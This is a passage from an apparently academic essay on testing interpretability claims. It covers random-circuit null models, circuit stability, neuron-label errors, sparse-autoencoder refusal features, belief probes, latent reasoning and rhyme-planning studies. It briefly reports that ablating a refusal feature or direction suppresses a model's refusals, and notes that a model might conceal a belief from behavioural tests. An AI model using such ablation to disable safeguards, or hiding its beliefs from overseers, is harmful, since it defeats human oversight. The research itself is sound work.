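Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness as the gap between its performance and the full model's, which was 0.2. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that we can't tell whether 0.2 is good without something to compare it with. They therefore built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reached a chosen size. A proposed circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to show, at the 5 percent significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90 percent of such circuits.

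The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits were 90 percent as large as the whole model. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The second result is less convincing, because when Shi and colleagues replaced the missing activations with activations from altered prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

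They also compared the circuit with an ideal one, and it failed all three tests.

| Test | An ideal circuit | The indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | beats the full model on about half the prompts | beat it on 24 percent |
| Independence | leaves the rest of the network with no information about the task | left some behind (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | has no unnecessary connections | could lose about 20 percent with little effect |

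These standards are strict but can be met. Two circuits deliberately built into networks met all of them, and a circuit that repeats earlier text, found in a small trained network, met two.

The indirect-object circuit outperformed random circuits, which shows that its success wasn't luck. But random circuits are weak rivals, and somebody might still design a different circuit that does equally well. Based on the minimality result, one candidate is the same circuit without a fifth of its connections.

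### Rivals from repeating the same analysis

A team can also produce rivals to its own circuit by rerunning the analysis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied automated circuit-finding methods to GPT-2 small and two versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B. They used three tasks, including identifying indirect objects, and repeated each search on 100 resampled sets of prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

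The average was 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the average was about 0.8, at which they would share about 89.

Changing the settings made a much bigger difference. One task was to complete prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two choices of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they did about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of prompts. On the indirect-object task, two circuits shared a single connection, but neither explained the model's behaviour well, since each disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

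Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. The measurement is merely imprecise if the circuits would converge given enough data, but several accounts fit if the circuits would still differ with unlimited data. Some of the instability is certainly noise. Even when the researchers calculated a connection's effect exactly, it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they used a fast approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

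They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a sensible check on noise, but a stable circuit may still have rivals. In the two-pathway network, a program that always tried A before B would return {A} every time and get a perfect score of 1.

### Finding an intervention that separates the rivals

Most of these comparisons measure how well each account fits. To decide between accounts that fit equally well, we need an experiment for which they predict different results. Hu and colleagues explain that switching off a component often isn't enough, because it can show that the behaviour depends on the component (*causal relevance*) but not what the component does (*causal role*). They recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then using it to predict where and when an intervention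 should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

For example, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, the two sides might duplicate each other, or they might depend on each other. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity departed from its usual pattern but quickly recovered. This result alone is ambiguous, since the silenced side could have restored itself or had help from the other. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Li and colleagues concluded that either side can maintain the activity, and that the connection between the sides lets one restore the other.

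We can design a similar test for the indirect-object circuit. Suppose two researchers agree that certain heads send later heads a signal about which name to avoid. One thinks the signal identifies the name by its position ("avoid the second name"), and the other thinks it identifies the name itself ("avoid John"). If we switch these heads off, both researchers expect the model to get worse at choosing "Mary", so the experiment can't show which of them is right.

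We can instead take the heads' activations from "When Tom and Anna went for a walk, Tom gave an apple to" and put them into the run on the sentence about Mary and John. In the sentence about Tom, the repeated name comes first. If the signal is about position, it means "avoid the first name", and the model should answer "John". If it is about the name, it means "avoid Tom", which gives the model no reason to answer "John". Wang and colleagues found in similar experiments that the heads carry both signals, so each simple account was partly right, though position had the larger effect.

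We can estimate how informative an experiment will be before running it. Suppose the position account gives "John" a probability of 0.9 after the swap and the name account gives it 0.1. Each "John" favours the position account by log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits, and each other answer favours the name account by the same amount. If the position account is right, the results will favour it by an average of 0.9 × 3.2 − 0.1 × 3.2, or about 2.5 bits per prompt. If both accounts give the same probabilities, as they might if we switched the heads off, the results will favour neither, however many prompts we use.

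This procedure can only separate rivals that somebody has thought of. It helps to include the dullest ones, such as the possibility that the heads respond to the prompts' wording rather than to the repeated name.

### When several accounts survive

If no available experiment separates the remaining accounts, researchers can report all of them, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends over picking one arbitrarily. For the two-pathway network, until someone sets A or B by hand, researchers should report that either pathway suffices and that both accounts fit the data.

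A list of 45,543 accounts is too long to read, so researchers need a way to summarize larger sets. They could report how often each connection appears among the surviving circuits, but frequencies can leave out important information. For example, A and B each appear in two of the three working circuits, but those frequencies don't show that every working circuit includes at least one of them. It may be more useful to check whether the surviving circuits all give the same prediction in the case somebody cares about, because then researchers don't have to choose between them yet.

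Another reply is that we should choose the account that suits our purpose. Someone who wants to monitor the two-pathway network can read its answer from A and ignore B, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to know about both. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides of the argument over dormant pathways could settle it by saying what they want to use an explanation for.

Judging accounts by their usefulness for a given purpose works when they answer different questions. It doesn't help when they give conflicting answers to the same question, such as what will happen if we delete a particular component. It also requires null models, since a method can look useful by chance. Researchers can choose a purpose that happens to favour the account they already prefer, so they should state the purpose and list the alternatives they excluded.

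People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm may find both replies unsatisfying. But they need identifiability most, because they can't claim to have found that algorithm while several algorithms fit the evidence.

The third reply is to choose the simplest account, or the one that does best on a longer list of explanatory virtues. How well this works depends on why there are several accounts. If researchers have allowed very flexible accounts, such as large probes, many will fit by accident, and preferring simple ones removes most of them. If the network contains several sufficient pathways, the simplest account is likely to leave some out, as {A} does. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their XOR experiments choosing the simplest account never left just one. It makes sense to use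 simplicity last, to choose among accounts that no feasible intervention can distinguish.

Some rival accounts may be impossible to tell apart by any test. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Two accounts of a network could be equivalent in the same way if they made the same predictions for every input and every intervention. Rival circuits are usually not equivalent, because they contain different components, and researchers can change those components and observe the effects.

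## Predicting behaviour the account was not built from

An account can do better than every proposed rival and still fail on new inputs, because researchers usually build an account and compare it with its rivals on the same kind of data. Written labels are especially prone to this. A researcher or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common, and some description will always fit. If "requests for phishing emails" fits seven of ten texts, "text about crime" may fit nine, and "text about people who want something" will fit all ten. Because a broad enough label fits any set of examples, fitting the examples it was written from is not evidence for a label. It has to predict something that nobody looked at while writing it.

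### One neuron on four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily a convincing label for a neuron fails on new text. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For each neuron they studied in the last layer, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from a collection of novels described somebody pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only one of these three collections could reasonably have given the neuron a label that fails on the other two.

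To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know which sets had strongly activated something in the model and which were random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| The most active for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| The most active for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| A random draw from the collection | 4 of 29 (14%) |

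The low figure for random draws means that the annotators weren't imagining most of the patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern is no reason to think that BERT uses the neuron to represent it. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other, so they tend to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences share a different topic in each. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The number also varied by annotator, with one reporting 40 patterns in 25 sets and another reporting 23 in 40 sets.

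Some directions in BERT did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 percent of the neuron-word pairs. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, we would expect this for about one pair in 13 million. Still, reading the top ten sentences from one collection is a poor way to find out what such a direction tracks.

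### From a label to a prediction

A label can predict both when a feature will be active and what will happen if we change it. To test both:

1. Write the label down, with an activation threshold, and stop editing it.
2. Use the label to derive new inputs that should activate the feature and new inputs that shouldn't. Take some from sources that played no part in writing the label.
3. Derive what an intervention on the feature should do to the output, in which direction and roughly how much.
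4. Run the tests, and count the two kinds of error separately.

Suppose a feature is labelled "requests for help with a crime". "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" should activate it, although the question contains no alarming words, and so should the same question in Polish. A question about how banks detect fraud should not activate it. We might also predict that removing the feature will cut the refusal rate for criminal requests from 90 percent to below 40 percent, and that removing a random direction will change the rate by less than 5 percentage points.

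The two kinds of error are *false alarms*, where the label covers an input but the feature is inactive, and *misses*, where the feature is active on an input the label doesn't cover. Suppose the feature is active on 100 of 1,000 new prompts, and we try three labels.

| Label | Prompts covered | Covered and active | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "requests" | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
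| "requests for help with a crime" | 110 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| "requests for phishing emails" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Someone who reads only the prompts on which the feature is active can't see any false alarms, and so has no reason to prefer the second label to "requests". Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because even the phishing label is correct for 91 percent of the prompts.

### Scoring 300 written labels

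In 2023 OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each label on ten text extracts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. GPT-4 used the label to predict the neuron's activations on these extracts, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues retested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that each label covered. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons were active on only 64 percent of the sentences their labels covered, and the labels covered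 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about the Declaration of Independence.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because of how the ten extracts were chosen. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. If one extract in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random extracts does is about 0.5 percent, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score. Sentences written from the label reveal the mistake because half of them mention 2001.

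The new test is stricter than the original claim. It counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, but the OpenAI researchers said only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Adding a threshold to the label, so that it applies only above a certain activation, would resolve the mismatch. The label would then leave the neuron's weaker activity unexplained, and later layers may well use that activity.

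Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the output. If certain neurons encode the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". The researchers ran swaps like this on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons, except on numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words had far more effect than either group. The network therefore contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels did not identify them well.

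The labels may have failed partly because each one describes a single neuron. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the strongest correlation accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Combining neurons did not solve the problem. They trained a probe to predict what a label covers from one or more neurons, and scored it by combining the two error rates into a number between 0 and 1. With one neuron, the probe scored 0.60 using the labelled neuron and 0.29 using a random one. With sixteen, it scored 0.73 using neurons with suitable labels and 0.69 using random ones.

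More than 30 percent of the OpenAI labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This label can fit whether or not the neuron is active on "pasta", because its defender can either count pasta as a related food or say that only pizza ingredients were meant. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing English with a formal notation, such as a programming language. An easier remedy is to list borderline cases before testing the label and mark whether it predicts activity on each.

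### The refusal feature and web text

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* illustrates how brittle features can be with a refusal feature that researchers identified from chat-formatted data. It reports that the feature failed to generalise to web text. The original experiment tested something else, so it is not an example of a label failing on new inputs.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using the model's activations on web text and the other using its activations on chatbot conversations. They put both kinds of text into the model's chat format. They separately computed the model's refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from each autoencoder's features. The web-text autoencoder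 needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the chat one. On 100 harmful requests, removing the best chat feature prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the best web-text feature was less effective.

The web-text autoencoder never learned a good refusal feature. Kissane and colleagues didn't test the chat autoencoder's refusal feature on web text, and their results don't show that it would fail there. In their closest test, they measured how well the whole chat autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations on web text. It accounted for 74 percent of the variation, compared with 81 percent for the autoencoder trained on web text.

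The experiment does illustrate a different danger, which is mislabelling a feature. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction was often active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the chat feature was mostly active at the end of a harmful request. Someone who had only the web-text autoencoder might have labelled its feature "refusal", and a news report about a bombing would probably have produced a false alarm. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare on the web for any of the autoencoder's 32,768 features to represent them. They studied a single small model, with one autoencoder per dataset, and describe their interpretation of the features as shallow.

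*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* provides better evidence on the original question of whether features keep working on new kinds of data. It tested whether autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 models could pick out answerable questions across several datasets. Within a dataset, ordinary probes did better than these features, which transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another. The worry about brittle features is therefore reasonable, even though the refusal experiment doesn't support it in the way the later paper assumes.

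### Systems that describe activations in words

Some newer systems, including the Anthropic tool that Šekrst and Geld criticised, write a new description of each activation instead of giving each feature a fixed label. Others, called activation oracles, answer questions about a model's internal states. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) presents a model that reasons in activations and can put its reasoning steps into words. The paper calls the model "self-explainable", meaning that the steps can be decoded and that the result shows some signs of being faithful. It adds that the term doesn't guarantee full transparency.

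These systems are language models, which are good at writing plausible text. The opinion post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a system may describe a model as reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activation encodes that. It adds that we can't trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

The obvious control is to have the same system write descriptions from the prompt alone. Suppose someone uses the descriptions to predict whether the model will comply with each of 100 requests. If she is right 85 times with descriptions based on activations and 82 times with descriptions based on prompts, the activations have added very little.

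We can also keep the prompt the same and swap in an activation from another run. If the description doesn't change, it didn't come from the activation. If it does change, it may still contain no information about the model's reasoning, because an activation also carries information about the text the model has read. The describing system might recover that text and guess how a model would typically interpret it.

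A system that describes a model's internals might only be recovering information from the prompt. To rule this out, researchers need cases where the prompt alone doesn't determine the correct description. For example, they could train one copy of a model to keep a certain password secret, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same prompt. A system that only recovers the prompt can't tell the copies apart. If the system being tested mentions the password for the first copy but not for the second, and does so across many passwords that weren't in its training data, its descriptions must draw on something inside the model.

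### Beliefs that may only be assumptions

Descriptions of this kind often attribute beliefs to a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we can't establish such claims by looking only inside the network. Researchers usually begin with a list of conditions for a belief. It should generally be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across many subjects, and guide behaviour. They then train a probe to separate true statements from false ones and check whether the direction it finds meets these conditions.

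States other than belief also meet these conditions. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, argue consistently from that assumption and plan the case around it, without believing it. If a model accepted statements in this way, a probe could find the same pattern as it would if the model believed them.

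A belief differs from an acceptance in that it should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. The lawyer would drop her assumption if a friend asked whether to hire the client as a babysitter. With a model, researchers could hold the evidence fixed and increase the harm a mistake would do, then hold the harm fixed and change the evidence. Friedman and Duede want interpretability researchers to combine their usual tools with tests of behaviour across many such contexts.

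A probe meant to detect truth can easily find something else. One probe that learned to recognise true statements by training on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, although later research overcame many such problems. A direction for "widely believed by experts" could also match a truth direction on almost every example in a dataset.

This is a strong argument against inferring belief from a probe tested in only one setting. But the argument depends mostly on varying the setting, which we can do as easily when reading a probe as when watching behaviour. Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone knows how to build a suitable dataset for this, but that is a practical obstacle and might not last. Watching behaviour can also miss a belief, because a model that consistently conceals it will behave like one that doesn't have it.

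### Predicting without explaining

An account can pass all these tests and correctly predict how a network will behave on new inputs without explaining the behaviour. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm, because the barometer doesn't cause it.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, like "(())", and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. New strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, showed which rule a network had learned.

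The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked whether more brackets had closed than opened at each point, using only strings of the familiar kind. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Networks with a single layer had no such heads and never learned the rule. The researchers report that their predictions improved when they used attention patterns as well as a network's size and training settings. This is a success at predicting unfamiliar behaviour from internals.

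Li and colleagues tested the natural explanation, that these heads check the nesting, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier brackets. In networks with heads that had always attended to the places where the nesting broke down, the change made the network apply the nesting rule less reliably, as that explanation predicts. A much more common kind of head attended to different places depending on how the string ended. In networks with these heads, the change made the network apply the rule *more* reliably. The heads were a good sign that a network had learned the rule, but they interfered with its use.

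Li and colleagues accept this result because they think predicting behaviour is worthwhile whether or not the account describes the real mechanism. Prediction may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy a network. But an engineer who tried to weaken the nesting rule by disabling those heads would have strengthened it. The method also relies on comparing many networks that behave differently on new inputs, and nobody trains hundreds of versions of a large language model to compare them.

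Their results also show why it matters which strings we intervene on, because an experiment confined to the training distribution would have missed how the networks behave on new strings. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and a network's loss on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its loss on new ones. A few single-layer networks even judged the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have been following that rule on familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors there.

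### What an intervention adds

In a *latent reasoning* model, several steps between the question and the answer consist of activations instead of written words. Researchers have looked for readable patterns in these steps. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested two such patterns in versions of GPT-2 small.

One pattern comes from Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with thoughts and feeds each thought back into the model to produce the next. On logic puzzles that amount to following links through a graph, Coconut's thoughts seem to represent several possible routes at first and then narrow to the right one. Earlier researchers took this as evidence of a search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control they built with the same training schedule but no feedback from one thought to the next. The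 other pattern comes from CODI, whose thoughts on arithmetic problems seem to contain intermediate results. The control's thoughts contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

They then removed the thoughts and measured how often each model still got the right answer.

| Model | Puzzles, with thoughts | Puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
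| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut hardly needs its thoughts to solve the puzzles, even though they closely resemble a search, but it depends on them heavily for arithmetic. This difference was not apparent from the patterns alone.

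*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) agrees that models rarely need their thoughts on logic problems, but is more optimistic about reading them. Where the thoughts were necessary, its researchers could decode the correct reasoning for 65 to 93 percent of the right answers. They also developed a way to find a verified line of reasoning without knowing the correct one in advance. It found one for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so the readings at least help predict whether an answer is correct. We would still need an intervention to show that the model uses the steps we can read, given how well the control without feedback did in the other experiment.

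Removing something shows only whether the network can perform the task without it. Aswal and colleagues also ran models on one problem while copying in activations from another, to see which activations would restore the other problem's answer. On the puzzles, copying in the thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, copying them all in together had a large effect in both versions of Coconut, including the one that got more answers right without them. That version's thoughts influenced its answers and often made them worse, much like the attention heads that hindered the nesting rule.

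Even then, a model may respond to changes that never occur in ordinary use. The researchers greatly amplified the directions in Coconut's puzzle thoughts to which its answers were most sensitive. This changed some answers, and significantly more than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, but acknowledge that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range. On arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive ones.

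An intervention can also succeed without showing that the label is right. Joad and colleagues found that steering a model along the direction for any kind of refusal had much the same effect, with more steering producing more refusals. So if someone labels a direction "the request is incomplete" and shows that adding it produces refusals, the result would support almost any other refusal label equally well. The label should also predict what kind of refusal follows. If the label is right, adding this direction should make the model ask for the missing information more often than adding the direction for harmful requests does.

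## Two published accounts assessed from start to finish

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, plans its rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded that the model often activates candidates for the last word of a line of verse before it begins the line, and then writes towards one of them. They had expected to find improvisation, in which the model would write most of the line and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

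In the main example, Claude has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely continuation is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about the newline, the token that separates the lines. If Claude improvises, no feature there should stand for "rabbit", and the words before the rhyme shouldn't depend on which rhyme is coming. If Claude plans, a "rabbit" feature should be active on the newline, and changing it should change both the last word and the words leading up to it.

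### The planning claim as an argument

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such features in a substitute network, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes. It replaces the parts of Claude that process each token separately with 30 million features trained to do the same job. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found that the end of the first line activates features for its rhyming sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, which later promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. As an argument, with *w* for a word, their account runs:

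1. Before the line began, a feature for *w* was active on the newline.
2. Its activity makes the model write a line that leads up to *w* and ends with it.
3. Therefore, the line led up to *w* and ended with it.

This avoids the trouble with the dormitive virtue, because we can identify the features without knowing how the poem ends. The "green" feature in Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, for example, is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelt. But the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the newline, and the account has no rule for how strong a candidate has to be to determine the ending, so we could have derived either ending from the same record.

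### Suppressing and inserting words

They then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" disappeared too, as expected if Claude had chosen it to set up a comparison. In another experiment, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green" at each token of the prompt in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline.

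They also inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases, presumably 35 of 50, since 70 percent of 25 isn't a whole number. Claude had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" inserted it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the "rabbit" lines shown as a success ends in "hare", so it isn't entirely clear what they counted.

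These predictions could have failed, since Claude could have kept writing the same endings. Lindsey and colleagues didn't preregister them, but they labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. They didn't specify which poems the account covers. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and say that either the substitute network missed the features or Claude doesn't always plan. A poem without the features therefore doesn't count against the account.

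The paper reports no null model for the poems. Chance can't explain why a line about moonlight ends in "rabbit", but the earlier words in the line might change whenever anything disturbs the newline. Inserting random features there at the same strength would show how much they change. The experiment that varied the insertion's position partly substitutes for this test, because the same features did nothing elsewhere in the prompt.

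### How much freedom the researchers had

The researchers had many features to choose from in the substitute network, and they grouped related ones by hand. They admit that the network imitates Claude imperfectly. On each prompt they fill the gap with error terms that nobody can interpret, and they copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published a selection of those. They also warn that their way of intervening guarantees some of the effects inside the network, so they rely mainly on changes in Claude's output.

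In a follow-up study, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) applied the same kind of intervention to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found that the choice of feature can matter a lot. In one model, inserting one feature raised the target word's probability to 3.5 times its normal value, while inserting another in its place raised it to 33,860 times. Even then the probability stayed below 1 percent, so the larger ratio exaggerates the effect. The best intervention strength also varied 25-fold between setups, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report the strengths they used for the poems.

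### A rival between planning and improvisation

A model might settle on the sound of the rhyme early but not choose the word until later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) helps to distinguish this from full planning by setting two conditions. The first, *forward planning*, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. The second, *backward planning*, is that the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

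Only evidence of backward planning counts against improvisation. An improvising model still uses the rhyme stored at the first line to choose its ending, so if researchers alter that rhyme, the ending will change even though the model never planned it.

Hanna and Ameisen found a process much like this in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, certain features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring its rhyme features forward. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for another rhyme, the larger models used the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 percent. To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. It reached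 that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the model didn't seem to have written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme.

The same models do plan over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" consistently, and switching off its "accountant" features made it choose "an" less often. When models had wrongly chosen "a", amplifying the features for the planned word helped, but amplifying random features didn't. The random features give the short-range claim a null model, which the poetry study lacks.

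Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *What's the plan?* that small models plan. They object that the evidence from Claude consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and they tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at a single token in new lines. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

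Their test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model supply the missing word. For example, a model that wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick" should still tend to supply "trick" when it sees only the rest of that line. All the models supplied words from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. They did so about as often for lines written under steering, which makes it unlikely that the topic of the first line explains the result.

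The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, so it could reach the new rhyme whatever words the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed that help, which makes their test more sensitive to slight preparation. Their test is also easier to pass, because a result slightly above chance is enough. A model that mostly improvises but slightly favours words that suit the rhyme could produce both results.

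### Looking for the newline effect in small models

Jacopin tested whether the newline plays the same role in small models as in Claude. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, the intervention worked at only one position, which was nearly always the last token of the prompt, next to the output. Random features also had their greatest effect there, though it was far weaker. A peak at a single position may therefore show only where interventions affect the output most. This explanation is less plausible for Claude, because its peak was a whole line before the rhyme.

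Jacopin next intervened at the newline and let the models write the whole line, collecting 8,640 lines. In Gemma 2 2B, the inserted word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't determine the rhyme several words later. The number of lines ending in the inserted word's rhyme family rose from 21 to 38, but when Jacopin excluded every line that contained the inserted word, the number fell from 17 to 0. In Claude, by contrast, the inserted word usually came at the end, where a plan for the rhyme would put it.

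The last experiment used no features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that differed, up to the newline, only in the word just before it, and replaced the newline's activations in every layer with those from the other poem. The rhyme followed the replacement in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. The activations of the two newlines did differ, so they carried some information about the preceding word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a useful distinction here. A position can hold a *planning-compatible representation*, from which a probe can read the coming rhyme, without being a *causally active planning site*, where replacing the activations redirects the rhyme.

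Jacopin concludes that the planning result was "not recovered" in these models, which is weaker than calling it false. Claude is much larger, and Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a finished line. The replacement also left the last word of the preceding line untouched, and Maar and colleagues' results suggest that most small models store the rhyme there. The experiment therefore shows that the newline isn't where Gemma 2 2B stores the rhyme, but not whether the model plans.

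Rhyme may also be an unusually favourable subject. In an earlier study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin looked for similar planning sites in programming and cooking, but the available feature sets had no distinct groups of features for either.

### Meanings read from attention and embeddings

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. In *LLMs Explain't*, they applied two standard methods that they expected to work, and ended up arguing against both.

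Some researchers infer relations between words from *attention weights*, the numbers that control how much each position in a text draws on every other. If an attention head gives a high weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog", they may say that the head represents the relation between a kind and its category. Abdelhalim and colleagues plotted these weights for every head and layer. The plots seemed to show linguistic structure, but they still did after the researchers shuffled the embeddings, added noise or swapped positions.

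They also found that by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position no longer closely resembled the word's embedding, because each layer mixes in information from other positions. A high weight between two positions therefore may not reflect a relation between the words that started there. This is a good reason to distrust the pictures, but Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either finding and don't say how they judged whether a picture looked structured. The loss of resemblance also doesn't show that information about the word is gone, since rotating the activations would reduce the resemblance without removing any information.

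In the other method, researchers train a model to predict a word's properties from its BERT embedding. The properties come from psychologists' *feature norms*, which record, for instance, that a dog has four legs. If the predictor succeeds, researchers infer that the embedding contains this knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues used three sets of norms and tried both a linear predictor and a small neural network. They also measured a ceiling by predicting each set of norms from itself.

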